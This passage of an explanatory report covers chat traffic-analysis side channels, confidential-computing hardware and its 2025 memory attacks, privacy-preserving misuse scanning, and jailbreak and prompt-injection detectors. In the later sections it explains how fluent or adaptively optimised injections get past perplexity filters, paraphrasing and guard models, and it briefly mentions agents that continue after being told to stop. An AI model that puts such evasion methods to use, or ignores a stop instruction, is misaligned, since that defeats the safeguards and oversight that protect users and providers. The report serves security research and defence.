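Few people ask a chatbot about money laundering, so an eavesdropper on a real network would face the base-rate problem. To account for this, McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated chats for every chat on the target topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning the eavesdropper would catch one in five target chats with no false alarms. For eight models, precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

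No one observed 10,000 unrelated chats for each target chat, however. The projection takes the false-positive rate from the test set and scales it up, so its reliability depends on how many unrelated questions were in that set. The published figures point to about 2,343, a fifth of the 11,716. Four models drop from 100% precision to exactly 10.5% when recall rises to 50%, and a single false alarm among 2,343 questions would produce that number:

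0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) = 10.5%

The "100%" precision means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,343 tries. By a standard statistical rule, zero events in n tries are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3/n, which here is 0.13%. At that rate, the classifier would raise about 13 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated chats while catching an average of 0.2 target chats, so its precision would be 1.5%. The result is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere from 1.5% to 100%. Even 90% precision at 20% recall would require a false-positive rate of one in 450,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 1.35 million unrelated chats without a false alarm.

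The researchers acknowledge part of this and call for a conservative reading. In its blog post about the work, Microsoft describes the precision figures as projections limited by the volume and diversity of the data, but still concludes that a government or internet company "could reliably identify users" who ask about particular sensitive subjects.

A single topic is also weak evidence for that conclusion. Most of the 100 phrasings ask the same yes-or-no question, so the answers probably resemble one another much more than answers about political dissent would. The unrelated questions came from across Quora, so few were likely to be close to the target topic. An eavesdropper would also need to tell money laundering from tax evasion or insurance fraud, which the experiment did not test. It also did not include conversations with several turns, which could leak more, or the mixed traffic of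 a busy household connection, which could obscure the pattern.

Repeated observation, however, helps the eavesdropper a great deal. If one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic, then at the pessimistic false-positive rate of 0.13% and 20% recall, one flagged chat raises the probability that a given user is among them to only 1.5%. If two of the user's chats are both flagged, the probability rises to about 70%, provided that false alarms are independent from one chat to the next. They may not be, since a tax lawyer could set off the same false alarm every day.

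The one-in-10,000 scenario also describes mass surveillance. Someone who watches only the connection of a person they already suspect starts from much better odds. If one in ten of the suspect's chats were on the topic, the same pessimistic rates would give a precision of about 94%.

### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. Random padding adds text of random length to each streamed token, so a 211-byte packet no longer indicates an 11-character token. Batching sends several tokens together, so an eavesdropper gets fewer and coarser measurements. Packet injection mixes fake packets of plausible sizes into the stream. The researchers measured padding on a live service and simulated the other two on recorded traffic.

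| Countermeasure | Service | Area before | Area after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data with every token |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Injected packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The figures for batching and injection come from GPT-4o mini, on which both countermeasures worked unusually poorly. Batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models in the simulation, and the researchers don't know why GPT-4o mini was different. But results from live services suggest that batching shouldn't be relied on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and the classifiers still reached 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent nearly 18 at a time, and the classifiers reached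 84.0%.

Injection also had uneven results. With packet sizes alone, it cut the figure for xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 90.0% to 72.1%, but the figure for Gemini 1.5 Flash rose slightly, from 81.0% to 81.7%.

The researchers conclude that padding probably removes the practical risk under current attack techniques. An area of 92.9% with padding can still fit that conclusion. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini on Azure had an area of 93.4% without padding, but its projected precision for one target in 10,000 was only 2.3% at 10% recall, so mass surveillance would produce too many false alarms to be of much use.

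The evidence for their verdict is still weak. They published no such projection for padded traffic and tested only one of their three classifiers on it. That classifier had scored 91.3% on the same model's unpadded traffic in the main experiment, so its scores differed more between the two unpadded runs than between padded and unpadded traffic. A classifier that scores 92.9% is also very useful to an eavesdropper who watches one suspect. Padding also doesn't change packet timing.

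For stronger protection, a service could make all packets the same size and send them at fixed intervals, whatever the model is doing, but this would use considerably more bandwidth and add delay. It could also stop streaming and send the whole answer at once. That would leak only the total length and the total time, but users would see nothing until the model had finished. Microsoft suggests that worried users choose non-streaming services, avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks and use a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN hides from the local network which service someone is using, but it often doesn't hide packet sizes and timing.

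### Which providers responded

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each streamed message, in a field called "obfuscation". Microsoft copied the approach, and Mistral added a similar field named "p". Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, had introduced this kind of padding in 2024 in response to work by Weiss and colleagues.

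Other providers declined to change anything, and several never answered. The researchers don't name either group. Their tests also covered models hosted by Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda, none of which is listed among the companies with fixes as of November 2025. Some of these companies already batched tokens, probably to reduce screen updates, and any of them may have added protection since.

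The figures for the 28 models all predate the fixes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack in practice. That is only mildly reassuring, because an eavesdropper who just records traffic leaves no trace on the service.

### The September 2026 benchmark

Newer measurements cover more kinds of request, under conditions that favour the eavesdropper. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 chats with ten models. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories, including summarising, programming and mathematics, and sent every prompt to every model 100 times. The eavesdropper again sees only the sizes, timing and direction of packets, and tries to identify the model and the prompt's category.

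The headline accuracy is 97.7% for the model and 76.7% for the category. The detailed results, from tests on prompts the classifier had not seen in training, are lower, at 95.7% for the model and 67.4% for the category. Random guessing would be right 10% and 16.7% of the time, respectively.

The result for categories uses only traffic from the model to the user. Requests also leak information, but in this benchmark it is rather trivial. A typical summarising prompt took up 1,388 bytes because it included the text to summarise, while a typical mathematics prompt took up about 78. A guess based on prompt length alone got the category right about half the time. Among the answers, the classifier confused programming and mathematics most often, since both tend to produce a series of similar steps.

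The strongest clues to the model's identity came from bursts, which are uninterrupted runs of packets travelling in the same direction. Using burst measurements alone, the researchers identified the model with 94.2% accuracy. When they removed all packet-size measurements instead, accuracy was still 95.8%, so a defence that disguises only individual packet sizes may do little to prevent this kind of identification. They did not test the padding that OpenAI and others now use.

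Changes to the prompt or the settings had more effect. Wrapping the prompts in additional instructions reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. These tests show how well a classifier performs under conditions it wasn't trained for, but an eavesdropper who expected the changes could train on them.

The benchmark's design limits what it can show about commercial services. It is a closed-world test, in which every chat belongs to one of the known models and one of the six categories, and the eavesdropper has labelled examples of each. Real traffic includes much else, and the classifier has no "none of these" option. The researchers also ran all ten models themselves, each with roughly 3 to 15 billion weights, on a server with two graphics processors. A commercial service would add load balancing, many simultaneous users and perhaps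 padding. The benchmark's 60,000 chats use only 60 prompts, so the figure for unseen prompts is based on ten prompts per category.

The model's identity is not very sensitive in itself, and the network address often reveals the provider anyway. Knowing the model would mainly help an eavesdropper choose the right topic classifier, since McDonald and Bar Or had to train separate ones for each service.

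Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of AI agents at work on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and answering clinical questions. A classifier identified the kind of task in about 85% of cases from a team's combined traffic, and in 66.5% or 78.0% from a single agent's traffic, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on one form of organisation and tested it on the other. All the agents used the same small model on a local machine, so these results too come from a much more controlled setting than an office network.

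### Weaknesses in the ciphers

Side channels work even when the encryption is flawless, but flaws in the encryption itself are a separate concern. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting classified systems, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat.

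Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) saying that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The problem lies in the mathematics of these methods, not in any one program that uses them. The companies wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum (quantum-resistant) standards. They want everyone to switch to those standards sooner, and they plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

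The statement includes no algorithm names and no estimate of the computing power an attack would need. The weaknesses are probably in the TLS handshake, because the recommended post-quantum standards replace its public-key algorithms, not the symmetric cipher that encrypts the chat afterwards.

In a toy version of a key exchange, both sides publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The user's device picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The server picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The device then computes the remainder of 10⁷, and the server computes the remainder of 17³. Both get 14, their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 17 and 10 still has to work out which power of 5 leaves one of these remainders. With numbers this small, trial and error is enough. Modern TLS usually replaces the powers with an operation on the points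 of an elliptic curve and uses numbers of about 256 bits, for which no feasible method of finding the secret number was publicly known.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, infers from the NSA's guidance of 2 December that these 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The guidance, as quoted by Garrett (2026) in *What do we do with keys?*, tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds the inference less convincing because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the NSA might have listed the same curves without any new attack.

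Valsorda's reading has some support beyond the list. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the most common curves, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. To them, an attack that is faster than expected can count as a break even if nobody has the resources to run it. As of 5 December, no published information settles the matter.

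The AI-found attacks that the companies published earlier did not break TLS. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) includes an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attack covers seven of the ten rounds in AES-128. In late November, Anthropic published research on the lattice problems that underlie FHE and the main post-quantum standards. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found this research interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. The joint statement describes the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to this research.

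If the key exchange turns out to be practical to break, anyone who recorded the handshake could compute the key and read the whole chat, even years later, instead of guessing its topic from packet sizes. Valsorda therefore advises operators to start with the key exchange and use ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for that step. Switching protects only later connections, so chats already recorded under the old method would stay exposed.

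## Confidential hardware: keeping prompts from the provider that serves the model

Key exchange protects a prompt only on its way to the data centre, where the provider decrypts it. With confidential hardware, the user's device encrypts the prompt for a sealed-off area of the processor, and the model works on the readable text inside that area. This is far faster than fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which makes a model about 10,000 times slower, but users have to trust the chip makers and anyone who can physically open the server.

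### How an enclave handles a request

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off area of a computer. In current servers it is usually a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory and blocks access from the rest of the server, including the operating system that the provider's staff control.

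An enclave would do little to protect prompts if the provider could load a program into it that copied them. The user's device therefore asks for an attestation before it sends any prompts. As the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the loaded software that changes if even one character of the software changes. The user's device sends a random number, and the server returns a report containing that number, the measurement and a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The report carries a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

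The device checks the signature, makes sure the random number is the one it just sent (otherwise the server could reuse an old report) and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can open it. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a similar chat system, in which the device and enclave agree on a new secret and the enclave proves that it runs on a genuine H100 in confidential mode.

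Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover the GPU as well as the CPU. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for Nvidia GPUs. Software inside the virtual machine sends the GPU another random number, checks the signed reply against Nvidia's records of revoked certificates and compares the GPU's measurements with the expected ones. The two chips establish a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. A separate attestation service can withhold other secrets, such as the key to a customer's encrypted files, until both chips have passed their checks.

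The GPU then runs the model on unencrypted numbers, at close to its normal speed. An H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference*. It relies on blocking outside access to that memory.

### Private Cloud Compute

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple set five requirements for it, most of which concern the software around the model. The servers must keep no user data after they answer, and technical barriers must enforce this because a company can break or change a policy. Apple's engineers must have no privileged access to a running server, even during an outage.

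Attackers must also be unable to single out one user's requests, so each request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address from Apple. Finally, outsiders must be able to verify all this, so Apple publishes the software in a public log, and its devices won't send data to a server whose measurement isn't listed there. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security consultancy, called the design exceptional, though not flawless.

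In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, but it does not own these machines. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company added a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system and a requirement that components that could leak user data have attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors' technology. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

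Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. It differs mainly in what outsiders can check. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source alternative, Google's privacy claims are difficult to verify because the code is closed and Google offers no compiled program for inspection. A device can still confirm that a server runs the software Google approved, but independent researchers can't examine that software to see what it does with prompts.

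Attestation shows which program is running, but that program may still be unsafe. Schambach and colleagues give an example from Kubernetes, a common tool for managing large numbers of servers. An administrator with full Kubernetes rights can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data, even though the hardware is working as designed.

### Measured slowdowns

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, because the server has to encrypt each transfer and copy it through a shared buffer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, also found that transfers that normally overlap have to run one at a time. Their employer, Phala, sells confidential hosting, but their explanation fits other researchers' measurements, which show little slowdown for work that stays on the GPU and much more for work that needs frequent or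 large transfers.

In a peer-reviewed conference paper, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that running Llama-2-7B in an H100 GPU's confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 4.4% to 7.5%. The loss shrank as prompts got longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. Intel supported the study, though the GPU tests ran on rented machines with AMD processors.

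Several later tests found larger losses. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, sent an H100 ten requests per second for Mistral-7B and five for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% respectively. (The researchers give 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower figure.) The first token took 21.8% and 27.8% longer to arrive, but these delays are weak evidence of what happens in normal use. The GPU could complete only about 1.5 Mistral requests per second, so requests queued for an average of over four and a half minutes even without confidential mode. In a more realistic test, with a fixed number of requests in progress, Mistral's typical response time rose by 12.3% to 15.6%.

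Schambach and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, a successor to the H100. Confidential computing increased the time between tokens by 73.9% when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35.2% when it handled 64. The 35.2% increase corresponds to a 26% loss of throughput. They report throughput overheads of 62.8% and 35.0%, which fit the measured delays only if they too divided the loss by the slower throughput. Some of them work for Scontain, which sells confidential computing software, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

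Confidential mode makes swapping models especially slow, because the server has to encrypt all the weights whenever it loads a model onto the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a single H100 that switched between several models. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%.

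| Test | GPU | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama-2-7B | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 requests at a time | About 26% |
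| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 request at a time | About 40% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Several, swapped in and out | Relaxed batches | 31–41% |

The tests used different serving software and settings, which probably explains part of the spread in results. None covered a model as large as those behind the leading chat services, which need many GPUs working together. A provider could make up for even a 40% loss of throughput by buying about two-thirds more hardware, but a similar purchase would not make FHE fast enough for chat.

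### The 2025 attacks on server memory

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on confidential hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require someone to attach a device to the server's memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the device for that attack costs less than 50 euros. Battering RAM requires only brief access to the server and leaves no trace. The university says attackers could get this access through data centre maintenance staff or government surveillance programmes.

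*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) had the most serious consequences for AI services. The attack used equipment costing under $1,000 on current servers and requires control of the operating system, which a server's owner already has. The researchers extracted a secret key from an Intel processor that was fully up to date and passed every official check. With that key, they could sign false attestation reports for any machine, including one with no protection.

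They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. In one demonstration, the front end of a language model service passed the attestation check while its workload ran entirely outside the protected area. A user of such a service would see a valid attestation and send prompts to a machine whose owner could read them. One compromised server can therefore undermine trust in others that nobody has tampered with.

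The chip makers did not dispute the results. In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. In a separate notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) says that an integrity mode on newer processors provides additional protection against Battering RAM. TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how the chips encrypt memory, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change this in existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

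The attacks matter most when the user doesn't trust whoever has physical access to the server. A small hosting company that rents out "private" AI on its own machines can attach a device to their memory, which someone who breaks into a well-guarded data centre over the internet can't do. Users often choose confidential hardware to avoid trusting such a company. Intel advises users to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the hardware is in a secure location, or accepting only specific, known processors. Apple's hardware ledger follows a similar idea, and because it requires two independent vendors, a stolen Intel key should not be enough by itself.

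### How the guarantee differs from a proof

FHE keeps the prompt unreadable on the server, and its security depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. With confidential hardware, the prompt exists in readable form on the server, and its secrecy depends on the chip design, the manufacturer's signing keys, the attested software and the physical security of the building. None of these is backed by a mathematical proof, and a newly discovered flaw in any one of them can suddenly expose users' prompts.

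The limits of the protection can also be unclear. Large models run on several linked GPUs. Yin and Wang found that attestation on Nvidia's B300 servers doesn't cover the software that controls these links or the routes that software sets up. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat model. Enclaves also don't disguise the network packet sizes that reveal a chat's topic.

Unlike the FHE systems, attestation proves which program the server is running. An enclave can also hide the model's weights from the company that operates the server. In a joint white paper, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs treat protecting the model as a goal alongside protecting user data.

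### Scanning prompts that nobody may read

An enclave that works as intended hides every prompt from the provider, whether it is a medical question or a request for help with a crime. A provider that wants to detect misuse has four main options.

The provider can put the scanner inside the enclave, where a classifier reads the prompt alongside the model, blocks it if necessary and sends the provider at most a short alert. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, attestation and similar tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access to user data. Users would also get better evidence of how the provider handles their data than a written policy gives them. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges.

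False alarms are hard to appeal because no employee is allowed to read the flagged requests and separate them from real attacks. The provider has to act on the classifier's output alone or ask users to share their text. Its engineers also can't collect missed attacks to improve the classifier. If the provider publishes the software so that outsiders can verify it, attackers may be able to test their prompts against the classifier on their own computers.

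Scanning on the user's own device keeps the text away from the provider altogether. This could work well against indirect prompt injection, because the user is the victim and wants the scanner to succeed. It is a weak defence against jailbreaks, because a malicious user controls the device and can disable the scanner or practise against it until a prompt gets through.

Detection without retention needs no special hardware. The provider scans each request while processing it and then deletes the text, leaving no stored text for thieves to steal or courts to demand. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, recounts how a lawsuit by the *New York Times* compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Even without retention, the servers still handle readable text, and users have to trust the provider to delete it. The provider also can't notice someone who splits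 a harmful project into a hundred innocent-looking requests unless it keeps some record of them.

The last option, not scanning at all, offers the most privacy but leaves misuse prevention to the model's own training and to clues such as payment details or unusual traffic. That is reasonable for a model whose weights are public, since a malicious user could run it without the service anyway. If the model is more capable and its weights are secret, a successful jailbreak could go unnoticed indefinitely without scanning.

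### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already offered approved business customers "zero data retention", under which it scans each request separately and doesn't keep prompts or answers. In August 2026, it previewed a way to detect misuse across several requests while still offering zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples including repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts and threats disguised as routine research. The system could also catch an AI agent that continues after being told to stop.

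Private Safety Processing keeps the text of past requests on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem, while the customer gets the full alert. The customer can then investigate and can share the text with OpenAI to appeal or help with an inquiry. Under an exception that predates the system, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

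This design solves part of the appeals problem, because someone allowed to read the text can check the alert. It suits companies that want to catch a rogue employee or a hijacked agent. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the customer holds the evidence and is unlikely to share it. OpenAI can still suspend the account, but it has to rely on its automated systems' findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover the consumer version of ChatGPT, whose users OpenAI knows much less about.

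The August announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate, so it offers no evidence of how much misuse the system catches. It also doesn't mention confidential hardware or attestation. The model and the automated checks need readable text, so some machine has to hold it, and the announcement doesn't explain how a customer could verify what that machine does. OpenAI promises that its staff can't see the content, a narrower assurance than the one Apple aims for.

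By late November 2026, OpenAI had added the system to its developer documentation, with conditions. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after notifying those customers in writing. It then keeps their text on its own infrastructure, in encrypted logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can go further and let staff read requests that its classifiers flag as possible violations. For customers without a special arrangement, OpenAI can by default keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to monitor abuse.

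Anthropic initially favoured monitoring over confidentiality. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic has since announced a programme that would let companies with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

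## Perplexity filters and prompt-injection detectors

A provider that can read its users' prompts can scan them for attacks before the model answers. The simplest scanners do anomaly detection in the strict sense, flagging improbable text regardless of its meaning. Later tools learn from examples of known attacks. Many tools of both kinds are free to download, so outsiders have tested them on attacks that the developers didn't choose, and the tools have often done much worse.

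### Perplexity

A language model gives every token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the formula:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from ten equally likely tokens.

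Ordinary text can mask a short run of nonsense when a filter computes perplexity over a whole prompt. Four ordinary tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2 have a perplexity of about 5.6, while four nonsense tokens with a probability of 0.001 each have a perplexity of 1,000. All eight together have a perplexity of about 75. If the four nonsense tokens instead follow 100 ordinary tokens like the first four, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 6.9. Many filters therefore score a text in short windows, so that a window covering only the nonsense still scores 1,000, and flag the text if any window exceeds a threshold.

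### Nonsense strings and fluent attacks

Perplexity filters became popular because researchers showed in 2023 that a computer program could find nonsense strings that jailbroke chatbots. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested filters against such strings on five small models of the time. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter screened only for nonsense, not for harmful content. It stopped at least 99% of the attacks on every model, and a version that checked text in ten-token windows stopped all of them.

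False alarms were a bigger problem. The plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions from a public test set, and the windowed version flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for automatic blocking and suggested running further checks on flagged prompts.

The researchers also ran an adaptive test in which the program looked for strings that were both effective and easy to predict, but it had trouble finding them. They thought simple filters might hold up better for text than they had for images, but warned that better search programs could change this.

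Attacks don't have to contain nonsense text. People write jailbreaks in ordinary prose, and language models can now generate fluent attacks automatically. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report by Google's researchers, includes a test of a perplexity filter against three automated methods of writing injections. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the filter caught 69% to 75% of the injections from the method that adds nonsense, depending on the model, and none from the two methods that write fluent English.

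The researchers repeated the test on the newer Gemini 2.0. The best injection developed without the filter still succeeded on 99.8% of test prompts when the filter was in place. The best one developed against the filter, using the same method, reached only 62%. They suspect that in such cases the defence merely hinders the automated search for injections, since those developed without it still get through. An adaptive test can therefore make a defence look stronger than a static test does, so the higher of the two success rates is more reliable.

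Perplexity also varies with the kind of text. Code, web addresses and mathematics are hard to predict, so a threshold that suits email may cause many false alarms in a coding assistant.

Attack text can even be more fluent than the genuine text around it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies documents that an attacker plants in a collection that a model searches for answers. It reports how often a randomly chosen planted document had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one. This measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC was 0.548 on one collection of general questions and 0.760 on another. On a collection of financial texts it was 0.197, because the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1. A filter that flagged low perplexity instead would also flag the most clearly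 written genuine documents.

Anomaly tests are still useful against text that is odd. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a test for prompts in code or cipher that takes even less compute, which is to count the average number of characters per token. Common words get their own tokens because they appear often in the data engineers use to build the vocabulary. Enciphered words are rare in that data, so the tokenizer splits them into many short tokens. The test needs no language model, but it also misses attacks written in fluent text.

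### Paraphrasing the input

Jain and colleagues tested another defence against nonsense strings, which doesn't involve detecting attacks. A second model paraphrases every prompt, and the main model receives only the paraphrase. Paraphrasing usually removes the nonsense but keeps the request, so the main model can refuse it as usual.

On Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing cut the share of attacked requests that got a harmful answer from 79% to 5%, the same as without an attack. On Guanaco-7B the share fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without an attack. On Alpaca-7B it fell only from 96% to 88%, because that model complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary instructions about 10% to 15% worse.

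The more recent *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested role-play and encoded requests instead of nonsense strings. Paraphrasing cut the share of successful attack prompts on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%, but on Mistral-7B the share rose from 50% to 60%. The study used only 20 prompts per model, so the rise on Mistral, from 10 successes to 12, could easily be chance.

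The fall on Llama, from nine successes to one, is too large to dismiss as chance, but a faulty judge may explain part of it. The judge was a simple program that counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a known refusal phrase, and it missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe. In a larger test without defences, at least 49 of the roughly 100 successes it recorded for Llama-3.1-8B were refusals. Niloy and Rahaman call their results on defences provisional. Each model also paraphrased its own prompts, so the comparison can't show whether one model paraphrases better or benefits more from paraphrasing.

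Attackers who know about the paraphraser can also write text that keeps its effect when reworded. In the Gemini 2.0 tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the best injection developed without the defence succeeded on 77% of test prompts despite paraphrasing, while the best one developed against the defence succeeded on 95%. The two other attack methods did worse after adapting, so paraphrasing hinders some attackers.

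Paraphrasing also delays every answer, because the main model can't start until the rewriting is complete. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, paraphrasing raised Mistral-7B's average time per prompt from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds. A detector can run at the same time as the main model, and the service can discard the answer if the detector raises an alarm.

### Guard models

Most detectors now in use are guard models, a type of classifier. Developers typically start with a small pretrained language model and train it to give known attacks high scores. The operator then chooses the score above which to block or report a prompt. Well-known examples are Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million weights, and detectors from the companies ProtectAI and Deepset. These models are much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, so they add little computation.

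Guard models learn what known attacks look like, while a perplexity filter needs only a model of normal text. Guard models are therefore closer to signature detection. Good grammar alone does not help an attack evade them, but an attack unlike the training examples may get through. They also detect only what their developers trained them to detect. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is trained to detect harmful content, and a hidden instruction to forward an email may contain none.

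Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared several detectors on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. He works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and he also tested his own detector. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that each of three other detectors flagged. The last column is for an ordinary language model that he asked whether the prompt was malicious.

| Kind of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama-3.1-8B as judge |
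|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreak | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempt to extract secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Harmless prompt | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

No detector did well on everything, and all three missed most of the indirect injections. The judge's results also depended heavily on how Fomin worded the question. Across four wordings, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and with the wording that produced the 93% rate, it also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

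Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4% is unusually low, but it is still high when attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million requests were jailbreaks, it would catch about 48 of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so only about 1.2% of the requests it flagged would be jailbreaks.

### Unfamiliar datasets

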